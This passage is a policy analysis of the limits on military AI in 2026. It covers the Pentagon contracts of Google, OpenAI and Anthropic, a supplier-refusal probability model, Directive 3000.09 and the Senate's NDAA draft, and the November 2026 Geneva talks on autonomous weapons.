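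This wording is broader than Anthropic's exclusion in one respect, because it mentions target selection and so could cover a program like Lavender. But it allows autonomous weapons if human oversight is "appropriate", and "should not" is weaker than "shall not", a difference that also divided governments in Geneva. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites an anonymous source who says Google has no veto over how the government uses its models. If so, the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* adds that Google must adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Both accounts rely on reporting by The Information, and outsiders can't check them because the full contract is classified.

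Google can still turn down particular projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Google's old pledge ruled out that kind of work. But the withdrawal was a private decision, and Google could reverse it without announcing a change of policy.

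Employees had far less influence than in 2018. Fortune (2026) reports that Google told staff it "proudly" works with the US military. Google could also now argue that its competitors had signed similar terms and that refusing carried legal and business risks. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, resigned in June. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* quotes his complaint that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. Two more researchers left in October, including the engineer Sofia Liguori. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) attributes her departure to the company's current military contracts.

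### What OpenAI's contract rules out

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, just after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The next day OpenAI published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It lists three "red lines" that bar the use of OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

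The contract is looser than the red line on weapons, which has no exceptions. The Pentagon "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", but may not use it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" when "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction applies only if some other rule already requires human control. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a July letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, as Warren (2026) quotes it, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not the same as requiring human approval of each attack.

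OpenAI's contract also requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, under the version of the directive dated 25 January 2023. For intelligence work, it cites the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, two surveillance and intelligence statutes, and an executive order. The Pentagon already has to follow these rules, so citing them adds few restrictions, though it lets OpenAI complain of a breach of contract if the Pentagon breaks them.

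The company says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes could not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, cite Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contracts to argue that the published language does not achieve this. The wording on weapons seems to support them. The sentence about testing gives the directive's date, but the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy". If the Pentagon dropped a requirement for human control, its lawyers could argue that the clause no longer applied. This is a practical concern because the White House told the Pentagon in a 2026 memorandum to review the directive.

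On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment under which the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system to carry out surveillance of Americans at home. The ban covers surveillance using personal data bought from companies, and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. The amendment addressed a real gap, since the government may lawfully buy such data and have AI analyse it, according to a policy expert quoted by Fortune (2026). But in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official said that the word "intentionally" leaves the government an easy excuse. The announced changes did not affect the weapons clause.

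OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It runs its models in the cloud, controls the safety filters, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the military. These limits could do more than the weapons clause. A drone that has lost its link cannot reach a model in a data centre, so OpenAI's models could not guide a jammed drone over its target. However, the company overstates the protection when it says that fully autonomous weapons would require software on the device itself. A model in a data centre could choose targets and send their coordinates to armed drones that still had a link, without anyone approving the attacks. OpenAI's filters would have to detect this, and Fortune reported in March that the company still planned to build some of the technical systems meant to enforce its red lines.

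OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy describes this option as the only way to force the government to comply. But OpenAI would first have to discover the breach, and ending the contract would not undo an unlawful strike. The government might also respond as it did to Anthropic's refusal.

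| Terms | What they exclude from weapons work | Company's power over use |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2018 pledge | Technology whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | Decline the work |
| Anthropic's exclusion | Lethal autonomous warfare | End the contract, if it learns of a breach |
| OpenAI's 2026 contract | Independently directing autonomous weapons where another rule requires human control | Run safety filters, end the contract |
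| Google's 2026 contract, as reported | Autonomous weapons and target selection without "appropriate" human oversight | No veto |

### What remains secret

OpenAI has published only extracts from its contract. The news site The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's contracts with the four companies and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February. That section might explain how OpenAI can check what the military does with its models. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent documents on classified networks.

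Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this language and that the document was an early draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI may well be right, but nobody outside OpenAI and the Pentagon can settle the question without the final text.

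On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Two months later, Senator Warren wrote that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts except that they allow all "lawful operational use". She asked for the full terms, and whether any of the companies had received narrower language that the Pentagon had refused to offer Anthropic.

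### Where company limits fail

A company's limits cover only its own product. Anthropic's exclusions do not restrict the Pentagon's use of Gemini, and Google's clause does not apply to a drone maker's recognition software. An army that combines several suppliers' software in one weapon could give each task to a product whose terms allow it. For example, it might use Claude to summarise the intelligence and another company's model to choose the target.

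A rival can also supply what one company refuses. The Pentagon reached an agreement with xAI for classified systems in February, before Anthropic's deadline passed, and with OpenAI just after it. When Google signed, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. Using several suppliers is sensible, since any of them can fail or raise its prices, but it also weakens each supplier's ability to insist on limits.

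Companies can withdraw their limits too. Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until the company deleted the ban in 2024. A signed contract is harder to change, but the Pentagon is unlikely to object to looser terms.

A supplier may not know how the military uses its product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in the strike on the Iranian school in Minab. Andreas Kirsch, the other researcher who left Google in October, told the BBC that Google seems to have "limited visibility" into the Pentagon's use of its AI. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, which relays the interview, adds that the reporting does not establish that Google's models independently select targets. OpenAI may see more because its models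 run in the cloud, but the redacted oversight section makes that hard to judge.

Openly released models are the hardest to limit. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. A licence may forbid military use, but the developer can't see whether an army obeys it or switch off the army's copy. The army can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Duffy reports that Chinese models of this kind had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing AI models. No American contract could keep these models out of a weapon. A law could still forbid an army to use them this way, because it could apply to any of the army's weapons, regardless of who wrote the software.

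### Six suppliers who each refuse 80% of the time

Suppose an army wants a model that can choose targets for a drone without human approval. Six companies could supply it, and each has an 80% chance of refusing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six refuse is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The army therefore has about a 74% chance of finding at least one supplier, even though each company would probably turn it down.

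The table shows the army's chance of finding a supplier under different assumptions.

| Chance that each company refuses | 1 company | 3 companies | 6 companies | 8 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 74% | 83% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 47% | 57% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 26% | 34% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 8% |

The army needs only one willing supplier, so with six companies, each would have to refuse just over 98% of the time to keep the army's chance of finding one down to 10%. Some of the eight companies the Pentagon cleared in May probably could not build such a model, since they mainly sell chips or computing. But new companies can enter the market at any time.

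Real refusals are correlated, because companies face the same customer and similar political conditions. Suppose each company refuses 95% of the time in a calm year and 65% of the time in a year when the government presses hard, and the two kinds of year are equally common. Each company still refuses 80% of the time on average, but all six refuse together about 40% of the time, compared with 26% if they decided independently. Shared conditions can therefore make a unanimous refusal more likely overall. But the army would still find a supplier in 92% of the years of heavy pressure, which are probably the years when it most wants the weapon.

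One company's refusal can also change what the others do. If the army approaches one company first and punishes it for refusing, the other five may become more willing to sell. If each one's chance of refusing falls from 80% to 60%, the chance that all six refuse is 0.8 × 0.6⁵, or about 6%. Something like this may have happened in 2026. Warren cites a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations, and trade groups told a court that their members feared similar treatment. A refusal could have the opposite effect if it encouraged other companies' employees to demand the same limits, but the protest at Google did not stop its deal.

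Even a company that wants to keep AI out of such weapons may have little reason to refuse alone. Suppose it would earn $20 million from the sale but would give up $50 million to prevent the weapon. If it were the only supplier, it would refuse. If it has five rivals that each refuse 80% of the time, its refusal prevents the weapon only when all five also refuse, which happens about 33% of the time. Refusing is then worth about $16 million to the company on average, less than the sale. If the rivals reason the same way and each one's chance of refusing falls to 60%, the value drops to about $4 million.

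If a rule binds all six companies, each still gives up $20 million, but no rival can take the sale, and each gets the outcome it values at $50 million. The army also can't punish one company for terms that the law imposes on all six. Companies that expected to earn more than the outcome was worth to them would still oppose the rule, but they would have to obey it.

The six companies could make such an agreement themselves, though competitors who jointly refuse a customer may violate antitrust law. OpenAI instead asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms it gave OpenAI. That would remove a disadvantage between suppliers, but the gap in the weapons clause would remain because the terms permit all lawful uses. A rule that bound only the six suppliers would also let the army buy from another company, write its own software or download an open model, so the rule would work better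 if it bound the army as well.

### What company limits can still do

Company limits can take effect before a law exists. Google adopted its pledge within months of the Maven protest, and Anthropic excluded lethal autonomous warfare from its government work while American law had no general ban on autonomous weapons. Passing a statute would probably have taken much longer, and until one passes, a supplier's refusal may be the only outside limit on what the military does with that supplier's product.

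A company that refuses can also deny an army the best product, or at least delay the army while it switches to another. In February Claude was the only frontier model available on the Pentagon's classified systems. Tech Brew's *The Pentagon challenges AI ethics* quotes officials who said that removing it would be "an enormous pain in the ass" and that other models were "just behind". Replacing Claude was clearly difficult, since Trump gave the Pentagon six months to do it. But if a rival is only three months behind, a refusal delays an army by roughly three months, plus the time it takes to install and test the new model. No published evidence shows that Anthropic's refusal delayed an autonomous weapon. Google's withdrawal from Maven may have slowed that programme, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

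The evidence is stronger that company limits can inform the public. Most people would probably never have heard of an "all lawful uses" clause if Anthropic had quietly signed one. Gamereactor's *OpenAI revises Pentagon deal after backlash* reports that after the dispute became public, many people uninstalled ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's app rankings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the company's handling of the announcement "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged, in a statement quoted by TechRadar, that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered". OpenAI announced an amendment three days after the deal.

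That amendment dealt with surveillance of Americans, many of whom are OpenAI's customers. People in places where an American autonomous weapon might be used are much less likely to be subscribers who could cancel in protest. This may be one reason the public reaction did not produce a stricter weapons clause.

Legislators could also draw on the wording of company terms, though the published contracts are more useful for comparison than as finished drafts. Google's wording includes "target selection", a task that a ban on autonomous weapons might miss, but a statute would need to define its word "appropriate". Anthropic's terms, which Glover (2026) describes as stricter than OpenAI's in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, would make a better starting point because they do not depend on other rules. A statute that copied OpenAI's weapons clause would forbid only what another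 law or policy already forbade.

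## The United States: a Pentagon directive and a bill to put it into law

No US statute bans autonomous weapons in general. The main limits specific to them are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that OpenAI's contract refers to. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, and within a week a Senate committee voted to put much of the existing version into law.

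### What the directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Paul Scharre, the analyst who studied Knight Capital's failure, led the group that drafted it (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). The 2023 version is longer, but Human Rights Watch (2023) found that it did not radically change the policy.

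The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate". A person could exercise judgment by approving each strike, or by choosing the area and the type of target hours earlier. The appropriate level may also differ between a ship's gun and a loitering munition.

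The directive's other rules are more specific. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and look for unexpected behaviour. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request new instructions from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive also adopts the Pentagon's principles for AI, which call for "traceable" and "reliable" systems. Governments cut both ideas from the Geneva text, and Human Rights Watch says the United States encouraged this.

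The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level.

### Why it does not require a human in the loop

Many people believe the Pentagon's policy requires a person to approve each attack. For example, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the directive requires human oversight in the use of autonomous weapons, and that putting it into law would stop the Pentagon from removing people from the kill chain.

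CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 directive did not require a human in the loop and never used the phrase. The 2023 version does not use it either. The directive explains how to get an autonomous weapon approved, and no such weapon could qualify if a person had to approve every attack.

The directive does not require a human on the loop in every case either. It treats some supervised weapons more leniently, but officials may also approve unsupervised ones. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that experts thought the revision clarified how to get a weapon approved but did not forbid any weapons.

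A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe current practice, but the department could change it without violating the directive.

### An anti-vehicle drone goes through the review

Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches a stretch of road and attacks two models of armoured vehicle. An operator can watch its video and call off an attack while the radio link works. If an enemy jams the link, the drone keeps searching and attacking.

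The Army first has to classify the drone. It is autonomous because it chooses which vehicles to attack within a general class. If the operator always selected the vehicle on a screen, the drone would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, provided it had no mode intended for autonomous use. The word "intended" leaves room for an office in a hurry to describe the drone as semi-autonomous even though its software can do more, as the software in Anduril's Altius can. The directive limits this by calling for a written record of why a weapon is exempt, and by forbidding commanders to use an exempt weapon autonomously without specific approval.

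The other exemptions are for certain defensive and non-lethal weapons. A supervised weapon does not need senior review if it defends a base, ship or vehicle with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, or if it defends deployed uncrewed vehicles. In both cases it may select only objects, such as missiles, not people. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are also exempt. A ship's close-in gun would probably qualify as a defensive weapon, but the Army's drone searches for vehicles to destroy, so it needs the full review.

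Three senior officials must approve the drone before formal development, which for smaller programmes begins after a preliminary design review. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Working from designs and plans, they would ask whether a commander can limit the drone to one road for a set time, what it does when it reaches those limits, and how it avoids hitting a tractor or a bus. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests.

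The Army then builds and tests the drone. Before units can use it, the drone needs a second approval from three officials, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research. This time they need evidence from tests, including proof that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. The Army must also have trained the operators, arranged to monitor the drone for new problems, and completed the legal review.

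If the Army later adds fuel lorries to the target list, or moves the drone from open desert to towns, it may need both approvals again, depending on whether the new use differs "substantially" from what the officials approved. A working group drawn from several Pentagon offices can advise on such questions if asked.

The deputy secretary's waiver for urgent military need covers only the senior review, so the Army would still have to test the drone and allow for appropriate human judgement. But the directive does not set a time limit on waivers or require anyone to tell Congress about them.

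The officials could probably approve this drone even though jamming would take people out of the loop. The main obstacle is the principle that AI should be "governable", which includes being able to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Nobody can send a command to a jammed drone, so the officials would have to decide whether a timer that disarms it is enough. The directive does not settle this.

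Officials also review and approve a type of weapon, not each mission. Commanders must use the weapon consistently with its testing, so an officer who sent the drone over a town would break the directive if testers had tried it only in a desert. But the directive sets no general limit on how large an area a weapon may search or how many attacks it may make. The major who sent a loitering munition over 400 square kilometres might therefore have complied, depending on the conditions officials attached to its approval.

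Outsiders cannot tell how well the process works. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official would not say whether any had. The process may have discouraged risky projects, or offices may have avoided it by keeping their weapons within the exemptions.

### Whether the 2023 version still applies

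Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators on 19 May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. According to The Cipher Brief, he was answering Joni Ernst, the Republican who chaired the hearing. Ernst had noted that the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion. She said the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate".

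Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. There seems to have been no public report of a new version by early December. The 2023 text is therefore probably still in force, but this is not certain because the Pentagon does not publish all its policies.

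In April, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the doctrine's prediction of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The doctrine also says that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but warns that relying only on AI raises serious moral and legal problems.

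Trump's memorandum could make the next directive looser or stricter. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials might count senior review as one of them. But it also requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. If officials applied that definition strictly to weapons, it would require more than "appropriate" judgement.

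Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, a week after the memorandum, warning that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops (Gallego, 2026). He asked what Hegseth would do to reduce the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 suggest that his concern about troops is well founded.

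### What the Senate committee wants to make law

The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules for autonomous weapons in its draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes them in detail. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds a list of requirements for each weapon.

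Operators must be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or end an attack. The weapon needs fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and it must give its operators enough data to monitor it. The military must also keep records of the data and logic the weapon used to select targets. The draft would write the directive's review process into law and make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions.

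A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With such a record, the Patriot units in Kuwait might have known about the false missiles that a battery in Jordan had already seen. The House bill includes a related programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk.

The committee also wants to ban the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban is absolute but covers only that decision. Liang reports that the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The quoted wording would probably also allow AI to interpret warning data. Software could still pass a president a false alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983, though the president would have to decide how to respond.

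| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Supervision | Optional | Operators must be able to supervise |
| Stopping the weapon | Must stop or ask for input if it can't keep to its limits; AI principles call for a way to deactivate it | A means to intervene or end the attack, with manual control as a fail-safe |
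| Records | Auditable technology and data | Data and logic behind target selection |
| Incidents | Monitoring after deployment | Central repository, including near misses |
| Nuclear launch | Not mentioned | No AI or autonomy in the decision |
| Who can change it | The Pentagon | Congress and the president, or Congress alone by overriding a veto |

The supervision requirement could change the result for the Army's drone. No one can supervise a drone that keeps attacking after jamming has cut its link, so a strict regulator would make the Army add a fibre-optic cable or have the drone disarm itself when the link fails. But Pentagon lawyers could argue that a radio link "allows for" supervision even if an enemy sometimes jams it. To settle this, Congress would need to add a sentence, most simply one that specifies whether a weapon may choose a new target after losing contact with its operator.

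Keeping records would also be difficult, because the operator's station could not save a target that the drone selected after losing its link to the station. The Army would need a recorder that survives the explosion, or would have to forbid the drone from selecting new targets without a link.

Under the House version, according to Liang, the Pentagon would have to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive but would have more freedom. House members have also looked at software that does not release weapons itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes House subcommittee language covering systems for "target development" and "engagement recommendation". Lavender and Maven would fall under that description, but a rule written only for autonomous weapons could miss them.

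### Judgement and responsibility in the senators' bills

The committee's text largely follows a bill from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the text, so the basic idea has support in both parties.

The committee's draft draws on two bills. The Coons-Reed bill supplied most of the framework, which keeps the directive's wording on judgement and backs it with technical requirements. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer credit Kelly with the idea of "ultimate human responsibility". An officer exercises judgement when she considers whether to allow an attack, but an army can hold her responsible for an attack she knew nothing about. If lawyers treated responsibility as a substitute for judgement, her signature might be enough even if she did not understand the weapon.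 The draft is better for requiring both.

Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff, also Democrats, wrote separate bills. Just Security found that five senators' bills on military AI differed substantially in scope and approach. The committee's version is less specific about domestic surveillance than the others, according to Liang. The senators who want limits are not trying to keep AI out of the armed forces. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary from Slotkin's office, begins by urging the Pentagon to adopt AI "at speed and at scale", using systems it has verified and validated.

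The committee's draft requires supervision and records, but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. These aims are compatible if the money for testing grows with the number of weapons, but the administration has proposed cutting the operational testing office's budget by two-thirds. With that cut and ten times as many weapons to test, the office would have one-thirtieth as much money for each.

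### What a law would change

The main advantage of a law is that it would bind the Pentagon no matter which company supplied the software. A firm that built in a stop function and a recorder would not lose the contract to a cheaper rival that left them out, because the Pentagon could not accept the rival's product. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" would also permit fewer uses without any change to its wording.

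If the bill became law, the Pentagon could no longer repeal the rules by itself, as it can while they are only a directive. Elected representatives would also have approved the rules, which answers the complaint that Anthropic was trying to impose its own limits.

Congress has already used the NDAA to restrict what technology the government may buy. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the fiscal 2019 act effectively banned government use of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and the 2026 act bans certain foreign AI products such as DeepSeek. Compliance with those bans is fairly easy to check because they apply to a list of products, but it is harder to determine whether a commander had enough control over a drone.

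Congress could update a law on autonomous weapons every year through the NDAA, which is as often as Trump wants the Pentagon to review its directive. Defence officials can reasonably object that a law would be too slow. Michael said he expects policy on autonomy to change more often than in the past, as the threats and the technology change. Congress could put only the basic requirements into law, such as records and a way to stop an attack, and let the Pentagon set technical standards. The Pentagon would then need a vote in Congress to stop keeping records, but could still change a test procedure in a week.

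The objection about jamming is more serious, because a law requiring a working link at all times could make American drones useless against an enemy with good jammers. Congress could instead let a drone finish an attack on a vehicle a person has chosen but forbid it to look for another. The Army would lose some moving targets, but that loss is probably acceptable until the Pentagon can show that its software distinguishes civilian vehicles from military ones at least as well as its operators do.

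### What the bill would leave open

The word "appropriate" would remain undefined. The list of required features gives some idea of its meaning, but a commander who watches 100 drones at once may be able to supervise them only in theory. Congress could ask the Pentagon to state, for each weapon it approves, the largest area, the longest flight and the greatest number of attacks that tests support. These figures could stay classified as long as the armed services committees saw them.

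If Congress wrote the existing review process into law without changes, the deputy secretary might keep the power to waive it. Trump's memorandum sets stricter limits on a different kind of waiver. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy, and any exception can last no more than a year and must be reported to the White House within 30 days. Congress could apply the same limits to weapons waivers and require reports to its own committees.

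Enforcement would depend mostly on Congress. It can hold hearings, demand documents and withhold money, but it has to find out about a violation first. The courts might help less. Anthropic had lost business, so it could sue when Hegseth ignored the conditions in a procurement law. A family abroad whose house was hit by an American drone would probably find it much harder to get a US court to hear their case, unless Congress gave them the right to sue.

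The directive applies only to the Pentagon, so it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has carried out its own drone strikes. A law that bound only the Pentagon would not cover the agency either.

An American law cannot stop Russia or China from using weapons that the United States has given up. It could still affect allies, who often buy American weapons and train with American forces, and Congress could make the same safeguards a condition of exports. But an American officer would have to follow the rules even against an enemy who did not.

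### The bill after the midterm elections

The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its cost and the war with Iran, even though it contained his provision. The rules on autonomous weapons are a small part of a bill that would authorise about $1.14 trillion in spending, so whether they become law depends largely on other disputes.

On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed. MeriTalk reports that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's cost. The House passed its own version on 22 July, by 219 to 206 according to MeriTalk, or 216 to 212 according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

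Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November. Greenberg Traurig reported two weeks later that committee staff were negotiating a compromise, which the outgoing Congress could still pass. As of early December neither version was law. If the compromise does not become law before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the committees have to start again.

Expiry might not hurt the rules on autonomous weapons much, because Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the committee's text, is in line to chair the committee and could put the same provisions into next year's draft. But he would still need Republican votes. By 12 November, Democrats and allied independents had won at least 55 Senate seats, five short of the 60 needed to end debate and 12 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Democrats had won at least 255 House seats, 35 short of the two-thirds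 needed there for an override.

### A new command for autonomous warfare

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up a command to put many more autonomous weapons into service. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. A four-star officer would lead the command, which would be the first new combatant command since Space Command in 2019.

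Vincent (2026) obtained a 30 November memo from the officials preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command and described it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The officials plan to discuss the command's special powers with Congress by 31 December, send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January, and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. They say its mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". If the command succeeds, the three officials who do senior reviews could have far more weapons to examine, and commanders would have more reason to ask for waivers.

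It is unclear how much authorisation the Pentagon needs from Congress. Vincent reports that a new combatant command requires a statute, but the National Law Review thought that only the command's special powers might require one. The House and Senate have not agreed on the Senate committee's plan for a similar command, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that the plan's prospects were doubtful.

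The officials wrote in their memo that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon could therefore go ahead with at least part of the command in 2027 even if the bill expires and its proposed requirements for supervision, records and a means of stopping an attack expire with it.

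## The 2026 Geneva conference and earlier weapons bans: can a treaty bind everyone?

Unlike an American law, a treaty could limit Russian and Chinese weapons, but only if Russia and China joined it. The CCW's 128 parties hold a review conference every five years, and at the one in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 they had to decide whether to start negotiating such a treaty.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding instrument. They wanted to finish within a year, according to *Росія не зняла заперечень*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна that relays The Guardian's reporting. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for the same deadline. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

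### A week behind closed doors

On the first day, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Its delegate had warned of this in September, saying that observers have no automatic right to speak and complaining that some had made "politicized" accusations against member states, according to a United Nations machine transcript. The parties had been arguing about this since 2023. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* recorded that their 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

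The November objection pushed most of the conference into informal, private sessions. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, a repackaged news agency report, describes a late draft that would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol". The protocol would mainly have set out how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and could have added new rules "where appropriate". One diplomat said only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, thought other countries were hiding behind Russia and said "nobody's innocent".

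By Friday night, technicians preparing the opening ceremony of the world chess championship had taken over the main hall, so the delegates finished in a smaller room upstairs shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday.

### What the parties adopted

The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus but did not commit to negotiating a binding one. Anews reports that the GGE received a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is due to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The parties could then adopt a treaty, a political declaration or nothing.

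The table compares this mandate with those of 2021 and 2023, using the wording in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) and a United Nations document (2025).

| Decision | Task given to the experts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" | 10 days in 2022 |
| 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" | 30 days over 2024–2026 |
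| 2026 | "Elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form | 2027 and 2028 |

The experts have therefore moved from discussing measures to listing elements, and now to drafting a whole text. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty, since the UN has told committees to "elaborate" conventions that became binding. But in those cases governments had decided at the outset to write a treaty.

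Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favorably, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC had urged governments in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) to launch negotiations on a protocol, and it said they had missed an opportunity. Austria's delegate had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

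### How many governments want a treaty

The number of supporting states depends on what they are asked to support. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties. Stop Killer Robots says more than 95 supported a treaty during the conference.

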